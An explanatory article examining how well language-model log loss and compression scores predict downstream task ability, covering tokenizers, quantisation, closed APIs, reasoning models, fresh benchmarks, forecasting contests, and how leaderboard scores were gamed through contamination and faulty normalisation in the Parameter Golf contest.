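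The correlation of −0.884 mainly shows that loss can distinguish a model with 30 billion weights from one with 300 million. Anyone using loss to choose between models of similar size should therefore look for a correlation among models of that size.

### Equal loss from different training data

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, a 2022 paper by Liu, Xie and colleagues, showed early on that models with the same training loss can differ in how well they learn later tasks. Its experiments used small models and simplified text, but similar differences can be seen in larger public models.

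In Huang and colleagues' data, Falcon-40B and Yi-6B have almost the same loss on mathematics papers (0.482 and 0.483). But Yi-6B solved 31% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 23% for Falcon-40B, despite having less than a sixth of the weights. Their developers used different training data, which is a likely reason for the gap.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that supports this explanation. They found that training loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stays the same, even if the developer changes the model's size, design or tokenizer. A leaderboard compares models from different companies, which train on different data.

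Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) report an extreme effect of training data in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained one series of models on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and another only on C4, a collection of web text. The C4 models did no better than chance on code and mathematics, although their scores on general questions improved predictably with size.

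Even among models trained on the same data, however, loss doesn't always predict skill. Schaeffer and Koyejo's 85 models were all trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, and the correlations between loss and benchmark scores were weak or close to zero.

Noise can explain only part of the weak correlation. Scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as they would between repeated runs of the same model. If those are ratios of standard deviations, noise limits the size of any correlation to about 0.55 for the noisiest benchmark and 0.91 for the least noisy. BLiMP, a grammar test, was the least noisy, but its correlation with loss was only 0.02. The models were also very similar in size and training, so the differences in skill that loss could predict were smaller than in a comparison of 80 assorted models.

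Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the rest by splitting the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer into parts. The format term is the loss from giving any of the listed options instead of some other text. The decision term is the loss from choosing the correct option from the list. A third term matters only when there are several ways to write the same option. Accuracy depends only on how the model divides its probability among the options, so the format term doesn't affect it.

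In this invented example, the correct answer is B.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 40% | 2% |
| Probability of B (correct) | 35% | 15% |
| Probability of C | 10% | 2% |
| Probability of D | 5% | 1% |
| Format term | 0.15 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Decision term | 1.36 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Total loss on B | 1.51 bits | 2.74 bits |
| Chosen answer | A | B |

Model 1 has a much lower loss on the correct answer than Model 2 but chooses a wrong answer. Model 2 assigns most of its probability to text outside the four options, but among those options it gives B the highest probability. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested 49 trained models with various tokenizers on four benchmarks and found that changing the tokenizer mostly affected the format term.

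Loss on ordinary text is even less closely related to accuracy, because most of that loss comes from tokens that have nothing to do with the benchmark question.

### Skills that appear suddenly

Models may lack a skill until their loss falls below a certain threshold, then improve quickly. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Du and colleagues used such thresholds in 2024 to explain sudden jumps in ability. Two models above the threshold can get the same score despite quite different losses, and a small difference in loss can come with a large difference in score if the threshold lies between them. Huang and colleagues therefore tested only well-trained models, and they warn that their result may not hold for models that have not yet acquired the skills being tested.

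Some of these jumps may come from how evaluators score the task. Suppose a problem has only one acceptable answer, 50 tokens long, and a model gives each correct token probability p. Its chance of writing the whole answer correctly is p⁵⁰.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (bits) | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.152 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.074 | 8% |
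| 98% | 0.029 | 36% |

The underlying predictions improve smoothly throughout the table, but the success rate does not rise in proportion to the drop in loss. The first improvement cuts the loss by 0.17 bits per token and would not be detectable on a benchmark of a few hundred problems, while the last raises the success rate by 28 percentage points with a cut of only 0.045 bits.

In this simple case, the logarithm of the success rate is proportional to the loss per token, which may partly explain the logarithmic relation that Xuyang and colleagues found for code. The formula is only a rough guide because real problems have many acceptable answers and a model's errors are not spread evenly over the tokens.

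### Whether loss can forecast task scores

Developers want to use the loss of small models to forecast how well a larger one will do on tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. Small, apparently harmless changes in the experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* lists irregular patterns that researchers have seen, including sudden jumps, scores that fall as models grow, and scores that fall and then recover.

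The 39% doesn't mean that the other 61% of cases are unpredictable, since some may follow a regular curve that is not a straight line. In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the results of training runs with up to 17 billion weights. Their formula skips loss and goes directly from computing power to accuracy:

−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy on a benchmark, C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants for that benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

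They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to forecast the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. In their comparison of methods, these forecasts were wrong by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with more than 4 points for forecasts that first predicted loss and then converted it to accuracy. The two-step methods often fitted the smaller models well, but errors from the first step grew in the second.

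Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, had more success with a different kind of loss. They measured the probability that models gave to a correct worked solution for each of 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, and related it to how often the models solved the problems. The fitted relation stayed stable when they used models trained with about 100,000 times less computing power than the largest. The constants in a formula based on computing power became unstable once the largest model in the fit used about 100 times less computing power than the target. However, the two methods' final forecasts were about equally accurate.

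Both replies show that task scores can be predictable when a developer keeps the training data and method fixed. All the models in the second study belong to one family, Pythia, whose developers trained it on a single data set. Krajewski and colleagues say their results depend on the data mix. Their findings can help a company decide whether to train a larger version of its model, but they don't show that a model with a lower loss than another company's model is better.

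### Models with rounded weights

Many people run quantised models, in which each weight has been rounded to save memory. The quantised versions of a model share the same training data, tokenizer and number of parameters, so comparing them avoids most of the confounding factors in other comparisons. Even so, a version with lower loss can be less skilled.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compared several compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B on financial tasks. SmoothQuant, GPTQ, AWQ and RTN round the model's weights, and SparseGPT and Wanda prune the model by setting half of its weights to zero. Perplexity, which rises with the average loss per token, was measured on Wikipedia text.

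| Version | Perplexity | Average classification score | Average score on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Perplexity ranks the six compressed versions correctly for classification, and it clearly identifies the two pruned versions as the worst at both classification and numerical questions. But GPTQ has a better perplexity than AWQ and scores almost 4 points lower on numerical questions. At about four bytes per token, GPTQ also leads RTN by roughly 0.02 bits per byte, as much as Gemma-4-31B's lead in July, but GPTQ and RTN score almost the same on numerical questions.

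The comparison may exaggerate how often this happens. Ye and colleagues also used Wikipedia text to set up GPTQ, which may have improved its perplexity on similar text without helping it elsewhere. RTN uses no text for setup. The models were also assistants rather than base models, and the Wikipedia text was not new.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found a related weakness in perplexity as a test of whether quantised models retain the meanings of rare words. Perplexity clearly identified versions too damaged to use, but it did not show at what level of rounding a model lost these meanings, or which of two models with the same perplexity retained them better. The paper's explanation is that common tokens make up most of the score.

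### How easy tokens dilute the score

A large improvement in reasoning can have little effect on the compression rate. Suppose a model needs 480 bits to encode a passage of 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), a compression rate of 6.00%, and that 24 of those 480 bits (5%) fall on tokens that the model can predict well only by reasoning, such as the result of a calculation. If a better model halves the loss on those tokens and is otherwise identical, it saves 12 bits, and its compression rate is 5.85%.

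The 12-bit improvement on the reasoning tokens amounts to only 0.15 percentage points, less than Gemma-4-31B's lead of 0.24 in July. But it means that the better model gives the correct reasoning tokens, taken together, 4,096 times as much probability. Another model could match the gain by predicting all the other tokens slightly better, since 12 bits is only 2.6% of the 456 bits for those tokens.

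The general formula is

improvement in points = compression rate × share of bits on the relevant tokens × fraction of their loss removed.

The improvement here is 6.00 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.15 points. The 5% share is an assumption, and the true share probably varies widely between a mathematics paper and a football report. With a share of 1%, the improvement would be 0.03 points, which is about how much the gap between two large models typically changed from the July to the November collection.

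Loss and task scores probably correlate so strongly across many models because more computing power and better data usually improve predictions of easy and hard tokens together. This makes loss on easy tokens an indirect sign of reasoning skill, though a less reliable one when developers choose different mixes of training data.

### Choosing text and tokens closer to the task

The simplest remedy is to use text that resembles the task. When Huang and colleagues replaced web pages with textbooks, the correlation between loss and MMLU scores strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93. When models solved GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs, loss on a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone.

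The textbooks came from the internet and had no stated dates, so some models may have trained on them. An evaluator who tries many texts and keeps the one whose loss correlates best with skill will find some high correlations by chance. The evaluator then needs to test the chosen text on models that weren't used to choose it.

Matching the text to the skill being measured matters less when the models differ greatly in size. For Tan and colleagues' 80 models, leaving out general prose changed the rank correlation with MMLU accuracy only from −0.871 to −0.884. Comparing models of similar size would better test whether matched text improves predictions.

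Another possible remedy is to count the loss only on selected tokens, while still giving the model the whole document as context. In the example above, an evaluator who counted only the 24 bits on reasoning tokens would find the better model's loss 50% lower instead of 2.5% lower. Those tokens are hard to find. Choosing the ones with the highest loss would also pick up random keys and unfamiliar names, and if one of the competing models supplied the losses, the selection would depend on that model's mistakes. A fixed rule, such as counting the numbers that follow an equals sign, avoids this but covers only a narrow skill. Selecting tokens also leaves fewer to count in each document, so the evaluator needs many more documents for an equally precise comparison.

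A more targeted approach measures loss only on correct answers, so every counted token belongs to a solution. An evaluator could use exam papers and model solutions published after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison. Results from Schaeffer and colleagues for very small models suggest that this gives a usable signal even when a model almost never solves the problems. But unlike loss on raw text, it requires an answer key, which may contain errors. It also penalises a model that would have solved the problem by another valid method, because the score depends on the probability of one particular solution.

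For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can remove the format term by dividing the probability of the correct option by the total probability of all the options. In the earlier example, this gives 39% for Model 1 and 75% for Model 2, which correctly ranks Model 2 higher. Worked solutions have no equally simple correction, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all the texts that would count as correct.

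Similar models are hard to tell apart even by their loss on correct answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured loss on the benchmarks' reference solutions for their 85 similar models, and the strongest correlation they found explains less than a tenth of the variation in scores. An evaluator choosing between two such models would still have to test them on the task.

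## Models that are closed, trained to chat or reason before answering

Log loss suits base models because their developers trained them only to predict the next token. Developers have post-trained the strongest systems to follow instructions or to reason, and most of these systems run only on a company's servers. Google's Gemma-4-31B can therefore top a leaderboard of base models that cannot include Google's Gemini models. The evidence linking loss to skill comes almost entirely from base models, so it may not apply to the systems most people use.

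### What a closed system's interface reveals

To score a text, an evaluator needs the probability the model gave to each token in it. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for one of the company's APIs, lists an option to return log probabilities for text the model writes, but none for text the user sends.

Probabilities for the model's own words can't replace the missing probabilities for the words in the test text. Suppose an article reads "Snow fell last night" and the model, given "Snow", continues with "is". The interface returns the probability of "is", but the evaluator needs the probability of "fell".

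The interface can also return the most likely alternatives to each output token, which allows a partial workaround. The evaluator sends the article up to "Snow", requests one token with its twenty most likely alternatives, and looks for the article's next token, "fell", in the list. Then they send the article up to "fell" and repeat. At four bytes per token, a 10,000-byte article takes 2,500 requests, each resending all the preceding text.

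If the true token isn't in the list, the evaluator learns only that it was less likely than every token listed. The missing tokens are the surprising ones, which add the most bits to the total. Suppose 50 of the 2,500 tokens are missing, and the evaluator assumes 12 bits for each when the real figure is 14. The total is then 100 bits too low, or 0.01 bits per byte, which is about half of Gemma-4-31B's lead in July.

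An assistant also treats the article as a message to answer, so it may begin by commenting on the article instead of continuing it. Telling it to continue the text word for word helps, but the score then depends partly on the wording of the instruction. The evaluator also has to switch off web search, because the system may otherwise find the published article and copy it.

Support for log probabilities differs between models and settings. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer turned reasoning off to get log probabilities because, they said, the API did not support them for reasoning output. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, describes a request for twenty alternative tokens that worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4-mini. Evaluators may therefore be able to score a model only in a mode that its customers rarely use.

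### Why post-training can raise the loss

Developers train a base model so that its probabilities match what people write next, including their mistakes. In post-training, they reward the model for good replies, which often differ from what a typical person would have written.

In this invented example, people on a forum answer a physics question correctly 60% of the time. The base model predicts the forum perfectly, and post-training then teaches it to give the right answer.

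| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 60% | 98% |
| Loss if the forum's answer is right (bits) | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Loss if the forum's answer is wrong (bits) | 1.32 | 5.64 |
| Expected loss on the forum's answers (bits) | 0.97 | 2.28 |

The post-trained model is much better at physics, but its expected loss is more than twice as high. The entropy of the forum's answers has not changed, so the whole increase is divergence, caused by training that moved the model away from the way people write.

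Style can have the same effect. A model that has learned to write polite, well-organised replies may assign less probability to slang, typos and articles that stop abruptly. Raw text also lacks the markers between conversation turns that the model saw throughout post-training.

Post-training may not raise every model's loss, since a developer can mix ordinary text into it or change the model only slightly. When a company publishes both the base and post-trained versions, as Meta does with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an evaluator can easily measure the effect by scoring both on the same new documents and taking the paired difference. That difference measures how far post-training has moved the model from ordinary text, and is weak evidence of whether the model has become more or less skilled. For the same reason, a ranking by log loss should not mix base models with post-trained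 ones.

### What a probability means after reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and its prediction depends on which chain it happens to write. Its overall probability for the next token x is an average over every chain c that it could have written:

P(x | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(x | text, c).

Nobody can sum over every possible chain of reasoning, but an evaluator with access to the probabilities can sample a few chains and average the true token's probability across them before taking the logarithm. If the true token gets a probability of 1/2 after one chain and 1/32 after another, the average is 17/64, which gives a loss of 1.91 bits. Averaging the two separate losses of 1 and 5 bits would give 3 bits, which is too high.

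Even the correct method overstates the loss on average when there are few chains, though the error shrinks as the evaluator adds more. The average over a few chains is still a valid prediction, because its probabilities add up to one. It meets the conditions of the guarantees for unseen text as long as the model generates every chain before it receives the token being predicted.

The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. A model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each of the 2,500 tokens in an article generates 1.25 million tokens to score 10,000 bytes of text, or 20 million with 16 chains of reasoning per position. Reasoning once per paragraph would take much less compute, but the reasoning would be less relevant to any particular word.

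Several papers from 2025 describe ways to train models to reason about ordinary text before predicting it. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, a model writes a chain of thought, then predicts the next token, and gets a reward only if that token matches the text. Like the simple award in the weather example, this reward is highest on average when the model puts all its probability on the most likely token, so training could improve the model's accuracy while making its log loss worse.

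*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) trains a model to reason about the next segment of text instead of a single token. The text supplies the right answer, so the method needs no human labels.

*RLP* (2025) uses a reward based on log probability:

reward = log P(token | text, thought) − log P(token | text).

The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the same model, which predicts the token without first writing a thought. With base-2 logarithms, a thought that raises the probability of the true token from 1/8 to 1/2 receives a reward of two bits. Because the logarithmic score is proper, this reward encourages the model to give probabilities that reflect its actual uncertainty, rather than the certainty encouraged by the match-or-nothing reward.

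An evaluator could measure the same difference on new text to find how many bits a model saves by reasoning. This skill has little effect on ordinary loss, which averages over many easy tokens. The saving is not a good score by itself, since a model that predicts badly without reasoning has more to gain. The evaluator should also report the loss with and without reasoning.

### People predicted text worse than small models

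*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) shows how much skill at prediction can differ from general ability. In its experiment, 60 people guessed each next token in random passages of web text, seeing the true token after each guess. Their average accuracy over 18,530 guesses was 29%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million weights, beat every participant.

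Practice didn't help much. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, so unfamiliar tokens explain part of it.

Measuring the players' log loss was harder, because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In a second game, 54 people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one from the model GPT-2-small, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. An answer of 80% for one token means the player thinks it is four times as likely as the other. Enough of these ratios determine the true token's probability. If a player thinks two other tokens are each half as likely as the true one and nothing else is possible, the true token has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 50%.

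Shlegeris and colleagues sampled about ten alternatives per passage instead of asking about every token. By this measure, too, people did worse than GPT-2-small, which has 117 million weights. Sampling so few alternatives tends to make a predictor look better than it is, but the players could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring confusing, which would make them look worse. Shlegeris and colleagues think the players' poor result partly reflects difficulty with stating probabilities rather than with language.

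These people could write far more coherent text than GPT-2. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability over all the plausible ones, including those that depend on an obscure name or a website's layout. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that language models may predict better because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning.

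Log loss therefore cannot rank all predictors by general ability. It works better among base models, which developers build and train in broadly similar ways. A reasoning assistant that uses tools is less like a base model, so comparing their losses is a less reliable way to compare their abilities.

### Scores from samples alone

An evaluator who can't get probabilities can still draw samples from a system. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) introduced a score called BrierLM for models that have no explicit token probabilities. These models predict a list of numbers that stands for several tokens at once.

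BrierLM builds on the Brier score, which is proper like log loss. If the model gives probability P(y) to the true outcome y, the score is

2P(y) − Σ P(x)²,

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes and higher is better. The second term is the chance that two independent samples from the model are the same, so two samples are enough for an estimate that is right on average. The evaluator adds one point for each sample that matches the text and subtracts one if the samples match each other.

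| Two samples from the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Both match the text | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| One matches the text | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Neither matches, and they differ | 0 |
| Neither matches, and they are the same | −1 |

The penalty in the last row discourages false certainty. BrierLM applies the method to runs of one, two, three and four tokens, takes the geometric mean of the four scores and multiplies it by 100. In the paper's experiments with ordinary language models, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.966 with log loss and a rank correlation of −0.991. The comparison included models at different stages of training, which differ greatly in quality, so the two measures could agree much less on models of similar quality.

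Sampling also makes it easy to score a model that reasons. Each sample comes after its own chain of thought, so the samples reflect the average over chains without the evaluator having to see the reasoning.

However, the score misses most of a model's skill at predicting rare words. Raising the probability of the true token from one in a million to one in a thousand lowers log loss by about 10 bits but adds only 0.002 to the Brier score. The score is also noisy. If 40% of positions score 1, 5% score −1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.006 after 10,000 independent positions, which require 20,000 samples. The runs of four tokens match the text much less often, so in a small test the score for the longer runs can be negative, which makes the geometric mean meaningless.

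Four tokens also cover different amounts of text under different tokenizers, so a comparison between companies' models would need a common unit, such as words. The assistant's reply format also remains a problem.

*Open CDLM* (2026) distinguishes a model's own distribution from the distribution of the output that users receive, which also depends on settings such as temperature (how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens). Samples come from the second distribution, so a score computed from them does not recover the model's log loss. Customers may find the behaviour of the whole service more useful to measure, but someone who wants to know how well the underlying model predicts could mistake a change in temperature for a change in the model.

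### New questions from recent text

Evaluators can also turn new text into questions, which any assistant can answer. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, a benchmark that a program builds every six months from recent scientific preprints. Its multiple-choice questions ask the model to put shuffled sentences in order, fit missing sentences into gaps, or pick the true next sentence from four candidates. Liang and colleagues keep the questions private until the test, then publish them and stop using them.

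The 2026a edition has 1,121 questions in eight fields. The table gives percentages of correct answers. The figures by type are plain averages over the eight fields, and the overall figure leaves out questions for which a model returned nothing.

| Model | Ordering | Gaps | Next sentence | Overall | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59 | 28 | 74 | 55.2 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 29 | 74 | 54.4 | 100 |
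| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61 | 28 | 68 | 53.4 | 99 |
| Grok 4.3 | 58 | 30 | 65 | 52.0 | 99.7 |

Each overall score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the first three could easily be due to chance. On the gap questions, even these models hardly beat random guessing, which would score 25%. Many of those questions may have no clearly right answer, because a program generated them and scientific sentences can often swap places.

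Kimi K2.6 officially ranked first with 70.8%, but it answered only 7.9% of the questions. Its score falls to 5.6% if unanswered questions count as wrong. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro returned output for every question and scored zero. Guessing would have got about 280 questions right, so the zero must reflect the answer format or the test software. In their first round of tests, Liang and colleagues allowed only 50 tokens of output, which a reasoning model can use up before it reaches an answer.

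Formatting also complicates comparisons between base and post-trained models. On ArxivRoll, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.9% and its instruction-trained version 27.7%, but Llama-3.2-1B scored 22.1% and its instruction-trained version only 12.6%. A score that far below 25% suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer, which ArxivRoll counts as wrong.

Liang and colleagues also use the benchmark to estimate how much public benchmarks overstate each model's ability. The main part of their measure divides the difference between a model's public and private scores by the average of the two. A model with 80% on a public test and 30% on ArxivRoll would get 50/55, or 0.91. But a model that wasn't trained on the public test could get the same figure if that test were easier, so the measure can't show contamination without a check on difficulty.

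*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests models on facts that have changed since their training cutoff. It searches Wikidata, a public database of facts with dates, for changes such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. A program then finds a later version of the relevant Wikipedia article and writes a question about the change. The model gets the article along with the question, so the test measures reading more than memory. In the multiple-choice version, one of the wrong options is the outdated answer, which shows when a model relied on its training instead of the article.

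Adding irrelevant articles made the task much harder for the models of the time. Mistral-7B gave the exact answer to 65.4% of the simplest questions when it saw only the right article, 27.8% when it also saw three irrelevant ones, and 7.3% when it saw seven. Log loss on short samples would not reveal this weakness.

Wu and colleagues criticise LiveBench, which collects new questions from sources such as mathematics competitions, for assuming that a newly published question contains new knowledge. An exam may reuse an old problem. They also object to the human labour such benchmarks need, which their own pipeline avoids. Human checkers found 96.7% of the pipeline's answers to the simplest questions correct. However, the claim that its questions are "strictly contamination-free" is too strong, because newspapers may report a transfer weeks before it takes effect, and a model's stated cutoff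 may be wrong.

Benchmarks of this kind test whether a system can use a text to answer a question, which matters more to most users than how well it predicts the wording. Unlike tests of prediction, they need an answer key, which can contain errors, and they yield much less information per page. A 10,000-byte preprint provides about 2,500 predictions to score but may provide only a few usable questions.

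### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting real events is the substitute closest to Dawid's original setting, in which a forecaster states a probability before anyone knows the outcome. A closed system can write its probability as ordinary text, so the evaluator doesn't need access to its internals. It can also reason and search the web freely, because the answer does not exist yet. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) used a live tournament in *WorldCup Arena* for this reason, noting that most forecasting benchmarks use past events, whose results are already on the web.

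The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the largest, or at least the best documented, regular contests of this kind that include expert human forecasters. Its *FutureEval* describes a tournament for forecasting programs, or bots, that repeats every four months with $50,000 in prizes. Professional forecasters answer some of the same questions.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 season. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

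| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well. The bots have clearly improved since 2025, but the change between the last two seasons is too small to draw a conclusion from. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so individual results still favour people. The team result may also somewhat overstate the bots' skill. If Metaculus picked the ten best of 274 bots by their results on the same questions, some were picked because they were lucky. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

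Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) concludes that the best AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

Event forecasts test judgement about the world, including the ability to find and weigh evidence, which text loss measures only indirectly. But the score measures the whole system, not just the model. Two bots built on the same model can score differently because one has better search tools, and a bot that copies prediction market prices can score well with little judgement.

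A forecasting season also takes months, needs paid experts and yields at most a few hundred scored questions. An evaluator with a downloadable base model can score thousands of token predictions from a single article in seconds. With so few questions, forecasting is a poor way to separate two similar models, but it is a good way to check whether a system can predict something people care about.

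## How the score can be gamed, and what stops it

Uncheatable Eval claims on its live board that the test is immune to leaked data and "cannot be gamed". The guarantees for unseen text support this only if a model's probabilities sum to at most one and the model has never seen the text it is predicting. Some ways of gaming the score break one of these conditions, while others meet both and still raise a model's rank without making it more useful.

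### Training on the test text

Old test collections can end up in the training data of later models, so the evaluator has to check that each model's weights were final before the text was written.

A leaderboard's date doesn't show whether a model was trained before the test text was written, because evaluators add new models to old collections. Jellyfish042, the account that runs Uncheatable Eval, sorts its results into monthly folders, and it kept uploading to the May 2024 folder for at least two months.

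On 26 November 2026, the live board listed four RWKV models with the date 31 October 2026 in their names. Its test text is almost certainly too old to be post-cutoff text for these models, because the organisers seem to have collected it by 29 June, about four months before the weights were made and earlier than the July collection that Tan and colleagues used. A copy of the board from 29 June shows the same scores for Gemma-4-31B as the November board, to three decimals, and different text would almost certainly have given different scores. The November board gave no dates for its test text, although its introduction mentions text from the past week or two, which would have been new to the RWKV models.

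RWKV's developers could have trained on this text, but the scores show no sign that their models benefited from it. Tan and colleagues tested earlier versions of the same four models on the July text. Unchanged models score worse on the board's text than on the July text, by an amount that depends slightly on their size. If the new RWKV versions had memorised part of the board's text, their scores should have worsened less than those of the unchanged models. The table shows the differences in percentage points of compression rate, with one to six unchanged models per row.

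| Weights (billions) | New RWKV on the board minus old RWKV in July | Unchanged models of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 7.2 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 2.9 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The comparison can't rule out a small gain, because the new versions might be slightly worse than the old ones for some other reason. Scoring the four models on text from November would show whether there was a gain.

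### Training for known sources

The board lists its sources in its column headings, and they include GitHub, arXiv, BBC News and AO3, a fan fiction site. A developer can train a model on more old text from the same places so that it learns their formats and conventions. The theory allows this because the model still hasn't seen the test text and its probabilities still add up to one. The theory's limit on how far a model can beat the true source of the text doesn't restrict the model's lead over a rival.

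Some models on the board already have very uneven scores. The table gives compression rates for two models of nearly equal size and one about six times larger.

| Model | Weights (billions) | JavaScript | Python | BBC News | Fiction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark-X2.6-4B | 4.1 | 4.53 | 4.92 | 9.26 | 10.94 | 7.19 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.2 | 4.97 | 5.56 | 9.18 | 10.60 | 7.28 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 24.0 | 4.54 | 5.04 | 7.94 | 9.25 | 6.56 |

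Spark beats the much larger Mistral model on JavaScript and Python but is far behind it on news and fiction. Compared with Qwen, Spark gains 0.17 points in its overall score from the five code categories and loses 0.08 from the other nine. Anyone building a coding model would want this result, so it doesn't show that Spark's developers were aiming at the leaderboard. If they gathered training data after June, they may also have trained on some of the test projects.

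An evaluator can check for narrow tuning by adding a second source of the same kind. Suppose a model leads its rival by 0.3 points on BBC News but has no lead on another broadcaster's reports from the same weeks. Most of its BBC lead then probably comes from fitting the BBC's house style.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

A fault in the scoring program can improve the score more than any amount of training. For example, if a fair coin chooses each symbol in a text of As and Bs, the best valid prediction gives each symbol a probability of 50% and loses one bit per symbol. A faulty program might credit the model with 90% for A whenever A appears and 90% for B whenever B appears.

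| | Credit if A comes | Credit if B comes | Sum | Loss on 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 50% | 50% | 100% | 1,000 bits |
| Faulty program | 90% | 90% | 180% | 152 bits |

The faulty program appears to compress random coin tosses to 15% of their size, which is impossible. If the credits at one position add up to Z, dividing each of them by Z turns them into real probabilities, so

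true loss = claimed loss + log₂ Z.

Here log₂ 1.8 is 0.848 bits, and adding it to the claimed 0.152 bits gives the correct loss of one bit per symbol.

Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, produced many real cases of gaming. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 processors to train a small language model, and its weights and code together had to fit into 16 megabytes. The score was bits per byte on a public set of web pages that the contest terms fixed in advance, so the contest shows little about keeping text unseen. But it is a good record of attacks on scoring code, because each entrant's program computed the entrant's own score. The contest's FAQ, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, even encouraged "aggressive, creative evaluation strategies".

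Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed the contest's 2,037 pull requests, the proposed code changes through which people entered. They excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 bits per byte as suspected leaks. The best verified score improved from 1.2244 to 1.058.

Many of the extreme scores came from n-gram caches. An n-gram cache counts which tokens followed each short sequence of tokens earlier in the text, and uses those counts to predict the next token when the sequence appears again. To save memory, entrants stored the counts in a hash table, where unrelated sequences can share a slot and have their counts added together.

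Suppose the current sequence has occurred ten times, and shared slots have raised the count for each of the 1,024 possible next tokens to five. A program that looks up only the true token's count and divides it by ten will assign that token a probability of 50%, whichever token comes next. The correct divisor is the sum of all 1,024 counts, 5,120, which gives a probability of about 0.1%. Dividing by ten therefore improves the score on that token by nine bits without any improvement in prediction.

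One entry with this fault claimed 0.3922 bits per byte. Another participant, AnirudhRahul (2026), replaced the divisor with the full sum and reran the program in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*. The score rose to 1.5134, worse than the neural network's 1.1474 without the cache. The entry's author had found the same fault and agreed that the whole gain came from collisions in the hash table.

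RoyiRa (2026), in *Record*, claimed 0.1003 bits per byte after adding a set of caches to a model that scored about 1.127 without them. At that score, the 16-megabyte program would compress text to 1.25% of its original size. Gemma-4-31B, which is nearly 4,000 times as large at two bytes per weight, compresses news only to about 7.5%. RoyiRa's entry included a table of six rules, all marked as passed, but none required the probabilities to add up to one.

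The organiser valerio-oai disallowed the entry because its hashed caches did not normalise correctly and because the program looked at the true token before deciding how to mix the cache's prediction with the network's. Looking at the token first is a problem even if both predictions are sound, because the program can give more weight to whichever one assigned that token a higher probability. The probabilities credited to all possible tokens then add up to more than one.

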